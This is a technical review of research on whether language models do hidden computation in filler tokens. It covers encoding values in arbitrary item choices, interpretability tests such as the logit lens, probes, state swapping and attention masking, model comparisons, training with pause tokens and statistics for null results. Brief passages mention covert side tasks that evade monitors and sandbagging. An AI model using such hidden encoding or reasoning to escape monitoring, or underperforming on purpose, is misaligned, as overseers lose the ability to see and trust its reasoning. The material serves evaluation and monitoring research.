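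One kind of text made encoding much easier. The model had to list several ways of packing items into a bag, and its choice of which items to include could encode a binary number. GPT-5.5 did this without extra training. When it had to track a value through 24 changes, it got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this works because the choice of items is arbitrary, so the model can use it for the code without spoiling its visible answer. Filler that a model writes itself offers similar freedom, since any animal can come next in a list of animals.

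Even when the hidden values are correct, the model may have calculated them internally before writing them down. Schulz and colleagues therefore also used a task that should require written steps. A ball starts under one of five cups, the cups change places several times, and the model must say where the ball ends up. In theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't track an unlimited number of moves without writing anything. But it could combine the moves in pairs, so the ten moves in their tests with untrained models are far too few to force a large model to write out steps.

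Changing the hidden text gives better evidence. Schulz and colleagues altered one value in the text of models that had learned to calculate this way. When the altered value came after the first three or four, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, as expected if they were calculating from the text, and others produced values that fitted neither the original sequence nor the altered one. When the change came earlier, some models ignored it and wrote the correct value, so they had probably worked out those early values internally.

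## Checking inside the model that the filler positions are used

Accuracy tests can't show whether a model works on the question at the filler positions, or whether its answer depends on that work. With an open-weights model, an experimenter can check the first by reading the model's internal states at those positions, and the second by changing those states and measuring the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that presents these techniques to non-experts, describes the first kind of method as showing what the model represents and the second as showing what it uses.

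| Test | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention measurement | Records how much each position reads from the others | Information could travel from the question through the filler to the answer |
| Logit lens | Translates a state into the nearest vocabulary tokens | An intermediate result is present at the filler |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the states | Information about the answer is present at the filler |
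| Blocking attention | Stops the filler from reading the question | The gain depends on reading the question, if it disappears |
| Swapping states | Replaces the filler's states with those from another question | The answer depends on what the filler holds about the question |

### The route from question to answer

Brauer and colleagues recorded DeepSeek V3's attention on 100 questions per condition, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" When dots are added between the question and the answer, most of the answer position's attention to the question shifts to the dots. The dots attend to the question, and at layer 40, 19–23% of the later dots' attention goes to earlier dots. Information can therefore pass from the question to the dots, from dot to dot, and on to the answer.

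Attention weights don't show what information the dots pass to the answer position. The dots might add the same vector there whatever the question is. Models also direct spare attention to "attention sinks", tokens that absorb it without providing useful information.

### Reading intermediate values

A model normally turns a state into a prediction only after the last layer. It rescales the state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) credits to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, applies the same step to the state $h_{p,\ell}$ at any position $p$ and layer $\ell$:

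$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{p,\ell}).$$

If "74" scores higher than any other number at a dot after the question about tungsten and carbon, the model's internal state at that dot probably represents tungsten's atomic number.

Brauer and colleagues used the lens on DeepSeek V3 as it added two atomic numbers with ten dots. The model got 244 of 1,000 sums right. For these, the first number was most readable at the "Filler:" label in layer 50, where it scored highest in 78.7% of cases. The second was most readable at one of the dots in layer 51 (57.8%), and the sum at the answer position in layer 59 (88.5%). Without dots, the sum was still clear at the answer position, but the two numbers were harder to read and not separated.

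The label comes before the dots, so some of the computation starts before the first dot. A run with the label and no dots would show how much of the gain comes from the label alone. The figure for the sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model answered all these questions correctly and layer 59 is almost the last layer.

The researchers repeated the readings with a Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method accounts for later processing by estimating how a small change in a state would affect a late layer. The results identified the same positions and layers, with percentages within two points of the first set.

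The lens also shows where the model goes wrong when its answer is incorrect. For the next comparison, Brauer and colleagues summed the scores across all filler positions in the upper half of the layers and checked which values were among the two highest-scoring numbers.

| Among the two strongest numbers | DeepSeek V3, right answers | DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | Kimi K2, right answers | Kimi K2, wrong answers |
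|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Their sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

When the models failed, they had usually retrieved both facts but not added them. The two atomic numbers are easier to read in these cases because the sum doesn't take one of the two places. On questions about capitals, DeepSeek V3's filler states revealed the right city in 58% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, so some of those errors began instead with a failure to retrieve the name.

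The researchers then tested whether someone who didn't know the intermediate values could recover them. A program subtracted each token's average score over all questions and listed the 50 strongest tokens. Across tasks and models, the right values were among the top two in 35–85% of correctly answered questions. A Claude model that read the whole list, but not the question, named the values within its first two guesses in 82–94% of them. When given the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%.

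Part of that success comes from the judge's own knowledge. On DeepSeek V3's sums of atomic numbers, the judge named both numbers in 82% of cases. It still named them in 39% after the researchers replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, presumably because the list also contained names of elements.

### Why a readable value may go unused

A value can be present in a state without affecting the answer. It may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, and later layers might never use it. This caveat applies to the logit lens and even more to probes, because training lets a probe pick up patterns that the model might not use.

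*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to report the value of one of several competing variables. On the trials where it chose the wrong value, a probe could still read the right one from the last layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the model often contained the correct value without using it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses. It split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into many small features and ranked them twice, once by how strongly the probe relied on them and once by how strongly the model's output did. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both the probe and the output relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe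 relied on and 1% for random features.

A model can also use a value that is hard for a probe to read. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the middle-layer states at the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, the probe read the count easily, but changing the states there had no effect on the answer. So if a probe fails to read a value at a filler position, the model may still be using that position.

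In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a four-layer model trained on 3SUM, the search for three inputs that sum to zero. In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens at the filler dots were mostly numbers from the problem and its written solution. In the last layer, the dot ranked first and a number from the solution often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the calculation and then overwrites it with dots.

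However, half of the model's training examples had a written solution where the others had dots, so the second-placed number could simply be the model's prediction of what would come next in a written solution. Each step in those solutions also depended on the last, and Pfau and colleagues' models mostly failed to learn to use dots from examples of that kind. Bharadwaj didn't change the states to see whether the answer depended on them.

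### Swapping stored states between questions

To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses the internal states it computes at filler positions, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question to another. Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question asks for tungsten's atomic number plus 93 (74 + 93 = 167). The researchers run both questions with the same filler dots. They then replace the target's cached keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with the donor's and let the model answer the target question. The target question's text stays the same, so any shift towards 167 must come from the donor's internal states.

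The pairs share the number to be added and differ only in the fact. This makes the result much more informative than a drop in accuracy, because damaging the states could produce any wrong number but would not be expected to favour 167.

| Task | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer, before → after | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
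| Systems of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, first one differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, second one differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

Rank 1 is the model's most likely next token. In the first row, the swap moves the donor's answer from rank 96 (95% interval 81 to 108) to rank 11 (8 to 13), so it becomes far more likely but usually still isn't the top token. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The effect grew with the number of filler tokens.

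Full swaps may be rare because the target question is still in the prompt, and the answer position can attend to it directly. In the equations, the swap changed 35% of answers, but most of the new answers were neither the target's nor the donor's. A mixture of conflicting information from the two questions could easily produce these errors.

Brauer and colleagues next tested whether the positions where a value is readable with the lens are the ones that affect the answer. With 50 dots, the filler region had 53 positions, and the first atomic number was readable in more than 15% of examples at 12 of them. Swapping all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up 70 ranks. Swapping only those 12 moved it up 65 ranks, or 93% of the full shift. Swapping the other 41 moved it up 12 ranks and never produced the donor's answer. For the second atomic number, swapping 16 positions recovered 85% of the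 full shift.

The number of positions can't explain this, since the 41 had much less effect than the 12. But the paper's claim that the remaining positions carry essentially no causal load is too strong. They still produced 17% of the full shift for the first number and 21% for the second, so some useful information is probably at positions where the lens doesn't detect it.

A swap also replaces both keys and values. A position's keys affect how much attention it receives, and its values determine what information the attending position gets from it. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which swaps cached states to study how models choose numbers, cautions that such swaps locate an effect without separating these two roles. Swapping only the values while keeping the target's own keys would help separate them.

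### Could the model just be copying the question?

Swaps don't resolve an objection from a 2023 discussion of filler tokens. One participant suggested swapping activations at the filler tokens between questions to see whether performance dropped. Another replied that a drop wouldn't prove extra computation, because the model could copy the relevant details into the filler positions and solve the problem there. It would then depend on those positions for work it might have done just as well without them.

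The equations provide evidence that the filler holds more than a copy of the prompt. The prompt gives a starting value $x$, from which the model has to compute the next variable, $y$. Across 1,824 correct answers, $y$ was among the two strongest numbers in the filler 82% of the time, and $x$ only 2%. If the model had only copied the prompt, $x$ should have been at least as easy to read as $y$. But the lens covered only the upper half of the layers, so it would have missed a copy in the lower layers.

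DeepSeek V3 also seems to copy some of the question into the filler positions. When the lens did not show the retrieved fact for a question such as Mozart's age plus 93, the strongest number was often the one given in the prompt. This is consistent with the computation hypothesis, because the model has to copy parts of the question into the filler positions before it can work on them there.

Swapping states between questions that differ in both numbers, for example with 35 + 93 still as the target but 74 + 20 as the donor, would show more about what information the answer position uses.

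| Model's answer after the swap | What it probably took from the filler |
|---|---|
| 74 + 93 = 167 | The donor's fact, or the name of the element |
| 35 + 20 = 55 | The donor's given number |
| 74 + 20 = 94 | The donor's finished sum, or all the parts of its problem |
| 35 + 93 = 128 | Nothing that changed the answer |

It's harder to rule out that filler only moves the computation to different positions. Without dots, DeepSeek V3 computes the intermediate values of the equations at the answer position, in the same order from lower to higher layers. If the dots only took over that work, the swaps would give the same results, and the rise in accuracy would need another explanation.

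To settle this, an experimenter has to measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on reading the question from the filler positions. Let $B$ be accuracy without filler, $F$ accuracy with filler and $M$ accuracy with filler that can't read the question. The share of the gain that depends on reading it is

$$\frac{F-M}{F-B}.$$

If filler raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and blocking lowers it to 52%, blocking has removed 80% of the gain. If blocking lowers accuracy to 35%, the model does worse than with no filler at all. That would show that the model relies on filler when it is present, but not that this reliance produced the gain. Brauer and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, but Baherwani and colleagues ran one on a different model.

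### Blocking attention in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers while preventing the filler positions from reading any earlier text. The answer position could still read both the question and the filler.

| Filler and solved examples | No filler | Ordinary filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no examples, first set of runs | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
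| Counting, no examples, second set of runs | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Random numbers, ten examples | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

Blocking removed almost none of the gain in the first row and none in the other two. The remaining gain can't come from the model working on the multiplication at those positions. The probability of the right answer shows the same pattern. In the first set of runs, its average log rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and 0.64 with blocked filler. If these are natural logarithms, the probability nearly doubled on a typical problem in both cases.

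The two baselines without examples differ by 15.5 points, although the model, the task and the number of problems are the same. Chance can't explain this gap, which is about seven standard errors. The baselines with ten examples also differ, at 70.3% in the first set and about 64% in the second. Baherwani and colleagues don't give a reason. They report 42.0% without examples in their training experiments, which matches the second set, and 69.6% with ten examples in their comparison of models, which matches the first. A different prompt or serving set-up is the most likely cause, since the serving set-up alone seems to have changed Qwen3.5-397B's score by almost nine points.

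Scores from different sets therefore can't be compared, but each row has its own baseline. In the second set, four baselines without examples average 41.5%, and four runs with ordinary counting filler average 49.3%, a gain of 7.8 points. The blocked run scored 48.8%, which is 7.3 points above the baseline average. The margin of error on the difference between blocked and ordinary filler is about 3.5 points, so reading the question could still account for up to half of the gain.

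Baherwani and colleagues also blocked one part of the text at a time. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by 2.7 points when filler tokens couldn't read one another and by 0.9 when they couldn't read the question. The researchers suggest that the filler tokens build on each other, but both drops are close to the noise. With random numbers as filler and ten examples, they write that blocking the examples lowered accuracy most, by 1.5 points. Their table shows a larger drop of 1.9 points from blocking the system prompt, and a rise of 2.0 points from blocking everything at once. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show which parts of the text the filler tokens draw on.

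The gain with blocked filler could come from the answer position attending to the filler, or from the filler increasing the answer position's distance from the question. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) shows that such shifts in position can matter. When it masked tokens instead of deleting them, the later text kept its shifted position numbers, and one of its estimates of shared information rose from 0.8 to 6.7 bits per token.

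The opposite block, which hides the filler from all later tokens but leaves the position numbers unchanged, would separate the two causes. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) used this block and found that, in a Llama model, it gave the same result as deleting the filler and skipping ahead in the numbering. It is therefore equivalent to the control that numbers "Answer:" as if filler came before it. If a gain survives the block, distance is enough to explain it. If the gain disappears, the answer position must read something from the filler, though that could be the same for every question. Baherwani and colleagues describe a mask that stops the answer from reading the filler, but they report no results for it.

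### Patching and probes in Qwen3-235B

The same group looked for the source of the gain on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Lists of animals helped Qwen3-235B a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped a little. The researchers ran the model with Fibonacci numbers, replaced the states at the filler positions in one layer with those from a run with animals, and measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

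$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}.$$

| Layer patched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching closes less of the gap after layer 30, which suggests that most of the useful information from the filler reaches the answer position between layers 30 and 70. A patch at layer 50, for example, comes too late to change the information that has already reached the answer position in lower layers. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But replacing the states at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the text, so it should close nearly the whole gap whatever happens later. They also call the animal states harmful in late layers,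 but the values there are close to zero and have no published margins of error.

Probe results fit this account. The probes were trained to predict the right answer from the average state across the filler. Their accuracy was at chance (20%) at layer 0, where the filler states can't yet depend on the question. With animals, it reached 67.3% at layer 30 and 70.0% at layer 75, compared with 54.0% and 54.7% for Fibonacci numbers. The animal probes did better at every layer from 15 upwards. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests there were only 150 test cases. The gap at layer 75 would then be about 2.8 standard errors.

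So information about the answer builds up at the filler positions in this task, but the probes don't show that the model uses it. The patches don't show that this information closes the gap either, because they swap one kind of filler for another and keep the question the same. Animal names could instead close the gap by putting the model in a better state for counting variables in general. Patching in the animal states from a different piece of code would test this. If those states helped just as much, the benefit wouldn't depend on information about the particular code.

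### Do the two papers conflict?

The results from DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B are compatible. Brauer and colleagues show that DeepSeek V3's answers depend on information about the question in its filler states, while Baherwani and colleagues show that Qwen3-235B can gain accuracy from filler that contains no such information. The models and tasks differ, and filler raised accuracy by up to 30 points for DeepSeek V3 on the equations but by no more than about 9 points for Qwen3-235B in the masking experiments.

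The two causes may operate in different tasks. In multiplication without solved examples, a small change in format or attention could easily help, and counting filler may do little more than cause such a change. The equations have several intermediate results that DeepSeek V3 can spread across the dots. Filler before the question also gave DeepSeek V3 no gain, which is evidence against a general effect of length, but not against an effect of the distance between question and answer.

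Both causes could also operate in the same model. DeepSeek V3 might store intermediate results at the dots whenever they are present, while part of its higher accuracy still comes from a shift in attention. Qwen3-235B might work on the multiplication at the filler positions when they can attend to the question, and at the answer position when they can't. The swaps test whether the answer depends on the filler states, and the masks test whether the accuracy gain depends on them.

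The most useful next experiment would be to run Baherwani and colleagues' mask, which blocks the filler from reading the problem, on DeepSeek V3 with the equations, where the gain is large enough to measure precisely. If accuracy fell from 61% back to about 31%, the gain would depend on information from the problem reaching the dots, and a general effect of distance or attention couldn't explain it. If accuracy stayed near 61%, the intermediate results at the dots would still be real and the model might use them, but they wouldn't explain why filler helps.

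## Comparing models and interpreting a finding of no benefit

When a filler test finds no gain, the model may be unable to use filler, or the test may have missed an ability the model has. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 480B, an open-weights model comparable in size to DeepSeek V3, from 43% to 47% on the letter questions but didn't help with addition. Someone who ran only the addition test could easily have concluded that this model can't use filler.

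### From "no gain" to "no ability"

A test must meet five conditions before a model's failure to gain from filler shows that it can't use filler. Otherwise, this common inference fails, because a model able to use filler might not have gained from it in that test.

| Condition | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The task contains work that extra positions can take over | Qwen 3 480B gains on letters but not on addition |
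| The model has room to improve | GPT-5.5 already gets 99.8% of the nested arithmetic right |
| The filler suits the model | Qwen3-235B gains from random numbers but not from counting to 100 |
| There are enough questions | With 1,000 questions and a third of answers changing between runs, a test misses a true gain of 3 points about 60% of the time |
| The prompt or training brings out whatever ability the model has | A small model gains nothing from periods, but one of the same size trained with pause tokens does gain |

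Small doubts about each condition add up. If each of the five conditions independently has an 80% chance of holding, and the test detects the ability to use filler only when all five hold, it will detect that ability in $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the models that have it. If we initially give a model a 50% chance of having the ability, a null result lowers that chance only to $0.67/(0.67+1) \approx 40\%$ (ignoring false positives). If each condition instead has a 98% chance of holding, a null result lowers it to about 9%.

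### The tests of 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more tokens to compute over. The researchers replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with filler tokens, each consisting of a space and three periods. For each question, the number of filler tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for it. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on two in the longer contexts.

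This answers the researchers' own question fairly well, at least for that model. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and dots produced none of that gain. But the tests were poorly suited to showing whether the model could use filler at all. On the other seven tests, written reasoning added less than 5 points or lowered the score, so filler could hardly have added much. On one set of science questions, the model already scored 96% without written reasoning. AQuA left plenty of room for improvement, but the model's 28% was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and algebra problems often have to be solved one step after another.

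The baseline also contained filler, so the experiment compared some filler with more filler. In every condition, the prompt included an invitation to think step by step, followed by a second user message requesting the single most likely answer. This text came after the question and was the same every time, so it amounts to about 30 filler tokens.

In tests from the same year, Sachan had the model write the filler itself, for example by counting to 20, and included three solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't improve, but they often got the filler wrong, for instance by skipping a number. GPT-4 improved by about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and a slightly different prompt gave a similar result. GPT-4 didn't improve on quadratic sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were noisy.

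Chat training had lowered GPT-4's score on a calculus exam by 9 points, and one reader suggested that the odd text had made the model drop habits from that training. Sachan could have tested this explanation by putting filler before the question, but didn't.

Sachan also measured the probability that GPT-3 models of several sizes assigned to the right answer on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and found no benefit from filler tokens. Sachan wrote that choosing these tasks was probably a mistake because they are mostly serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before. Some problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, can be solved either serially or in parallel. Euclid's method uses repeated division, and each division needs the remainder from the previous one. With enough positions, a model could instead test every candidate divisor at once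 and pick the largest that divides both numbers.

The gains found since then, in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and later models, involved different tasks as well as newer models. Running the equation problems from Brauer and colleagues on an old open-weights model would help show how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

### Thirteen models with the same filler

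Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models two tasks with ten solved examples, and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These four models show the range of results. The intervals treat the two runs as unpaired.

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | +11.2 | 6.8 to 15.6 |
| | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | +10.0 | 6.3 to 13.7 |
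| DeepSeek V3.2 | Arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% | −1.8 | −5.9 to 2.3 |
| | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% | +7.3 | 3.5 to 11.1 |
| GLM-5 | Arithmetic | 11.9% | 13.4% | +1.5 | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| | Multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% | −3.0 | −7.3 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.1 | (0.2 at most) |
| | Multiplication | 98.5% | 100.0% | +1.5 | (1.5 at most) |

GLM-5's result on multiplication is fairly informative because the model had plenty of room to improve, several other models gained on the same problems, and the interval rules out a gain of more than 1.3 points. But the result covers only one filler at one length. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the margins of error are consistent with about 10,000 answers per condition and limit the gain from counting to about 0.9 points. This limit doesn't apply to other fillers.

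GPT-5.5 made 15 errors in 1,000 multiplications without filler and none with it. If the researchers kept all 1,000 answers in both conditions, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 16,000 tests. But GPT-5.5 doesn't allow prefill, so the researchers may have discarded the outputs for the 15 difficult problems. The margin of error can't show whether this happened, because it is zero for a score of 100% at any sample size.

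GPT-5.5's arithmetic baseline is also surprisingly high, given that GPT-5.2 scored only 23.2% on the same problems. Either GPT-5.5 is much better at answering immediately, or it did some reasoning that the researchers couldn't see.

### Why the comparison isn't a ranking

Baherwani and colleagues present these results as evidence about each model separately and warn against using them to rank the models. The order changes with the task. On multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.0, but on arithmetic DeepSeek lost 1.8 points while Gemini gained 10.7.

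Which model benefits more from filler also depends on the measure. On multiplication, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 10.0 percentage points and Kimi K2.5's by 3.1, from 92.0% to 95.1%. But it removed 35% of Opus 4.5's errors and 39% of Kimi K2.5's, so Kimi K2.5 benefited more by that measure.

Even on one task and one measure, models can rank differently because of noise. Opus 4.5's gain on multiplication was 2.7 points larger than DeepSeek V3.2's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 points.

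The researchers also had no control over the servers used for the comparison, because they ran all of it through OpenRouter. They did run Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines as well.

| Qwen3.5-397B, ten examples, no filler | Own server | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 90.6% | 99.3% |
| Arithmetic | 0.9% | 18.9% |

The 18-point gap on arithmetic is larger than every filler gain in the comparison except the doubtful 30-point gain for Opus 4.6. On multiplication, the choice of server determines whether the model has any room to improve. Providers can compress a model's weights, format the conversation differently or add their own instructions, and any of these could change the score.

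Compression alone doesn't seem to remove the effect of filler. Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved the results of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both when they used the models through commercial interfaces and when they ran local copies compressed to 4 bits per weight.

The greater danger is a change of server during the test. If baseline requests go to one provider and filler requests to another, the difference between them will look like uplift. The experimenter should fix the provider where the service allows it and alternate requests with and without filler, so that any change affects both conditions equally.

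### Newer models

None of the 13 models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and developers have published little about filler in newer ones. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it believed the model could benefit "to a limited extent" from filler, but it gave no figures. It argued that reasoning done with filler must be almost strictly parallel and so poses much less risk than hidden sequential reasoning would.

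Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no filler test in its table of contents, but it does include tests of whether a model can complete a side task without a monitor noticing. On one of these, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with it on. The model can therefore do some covert work without a chain of thought, but the test doesn't show whether extra tokens would help it do more.

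### Training as a stronger test

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model has but doesn't normally show. Putting solved examples in the prompt is a mild form, and training is a stronger one. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic considers this a relatively small risk in tests of hidden reasoning on simple maths problems, because it isn't obvious what would follow from a high or low score.

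*Think before you speak* shows how much the timing of training with filler tokens matters. The researchers added a new "pause" token to a model with a billion parameters. During pretraining, they scattered copies of it through the text, at about 10% of positions, without training the model to predict them. During fine-tuning and testing on each task, they put 10 or 50 copies between the question and the answer. They compared all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning, each with or without pause tokens, on nine tasks.

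| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in fine-tuning and test | Result compared with no pauses at all |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | (Baseline) |
| No | Yes | Smaller gains on about five tasks, a loss on GSM8K |
| Yes | No | Clear gains on two tasks |
| Yes | Yes | Gains on eight tasks |

With pauses at both stages, the score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 8 points on a test of common sense, and by 1 point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Each figure is the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses, which slightly overstates the gains, though hardly enough to matter for SQuAD. The third row shows that better pretraining explains only part of the benefit, because on most tasks the model needed the pauses when it answered.

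Ordinary periods didn't help the baseline model. That result was accurate for that model as it stood, but it would have been a poor guide to what a model of the same size and design could learn. Still, pretraining on 200 billion tokens with pauses probably created the ability to use them rather than revealing it. A gain after brief fine-tuning would be better evidence that the original model already had most of what it needed.

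A model trained with filler also needs to be compared with a separate model that had the same training without filler, as the researchers did. The models they fine-tuned with pauses did worse when the pauses were removed than models fine-tuned in the standard way, so comparing such a model with and without its filler would exaggerate the gain from filler.

Baherwani and colleagues tried two kinds of training on Qwen3-235B. In the first, they fine-tuned it on filler and answers that Opus 4.5 had written for arithmetic problems. They varied the filler (counting or ellipses), trained on either the whole output or only the answer, and used either all the problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler. In every version, the model got better at arithmetic, but filler did not improve its performance further.

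The researchers say this is expected because Opus 4.5's useful computation happens inside the network and leaves no trace in the filler for another model to copy. That explains why learning to write the filler wouldn't help, but not fully why learning to give the right answer after it didn't help, since that training also adjusts how the model computes at the filler positions. Arithmetic may have been a bad choice of task. Qwen3-235B got only 11% of these problems right to begin with, and none of the 17 fillers had improved its score.

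The second attempt used reinforcement learning on multiplication, where the model was stronger. The model wrote its own filler and got a reward only when its product was exactly right. Over 114 training steps, its accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. The model soon settled on a few kinds of filler, mainly the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. But in the final test on 10,000 problems, its accuracy was about the same with and without filler.

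### Reporting a null result as a limit

"No significant gain" says little unless the reader knows how large a gain the test could have missed. A confidence interval shows this. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B scored 73.19% without filler and 73.62% with random numbers as prefilled filler, a difference of 0.43 points. With 10,000 problems in each condition, the standard error of the difference, treated as unpaired, is

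$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7362 \times 0.2638 + 0.7319 \times 0.2681}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.62 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval is

$$0.43 \pm 1.96 \times 0.62 \approx -0.8 \text{ to } 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

The result is consistent with no effect, a small loss or a gain of up to 1.7 points, but not with a gain like Opus 4.5's 10 points. With the same scores on only 1,000 problems, the interval would run from −3.4 to 4.3 points and include gains as large as some that other models have shown. If both conditions used the same 10,000 problems and 20% of the answers changed, a paired calculation would narrow the original interval to between −0.4 and 1.3 points.

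To claim that filler has no worthwhile effect, the experimenter should decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would matter, $\delta$, and then check whether the upper limit falls below it. A one-sided 95% limit is enough for this, because the claim concerns only how large the gain could be. If filler has no effect and a share $c$ of answers changes between conditions, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of success is about

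$$n = \frac{c\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, ruling out a gain of 2 points takes about 3,100 questions, and ruling out a gain of 1 point takes about 12,400.

An interval can also be narrow because the model had no room to improve on the test, as with GPT-5.5 on nested arithmetic. A report of a null result should therefore give the baseline accuracy next to the limit, along with the task, the filler and its length, the number of solved examples, any training and the server.

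Testing several fillers allows a broader claim. To say that none of five fillers helps by 2 points or more, the experimenter needs all five upper limits to be below 2. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because the experimenter can't make the claim if even one limit is 2 or higher. It requires more questions than testing one filler, because all five limits must be below 2 at once.
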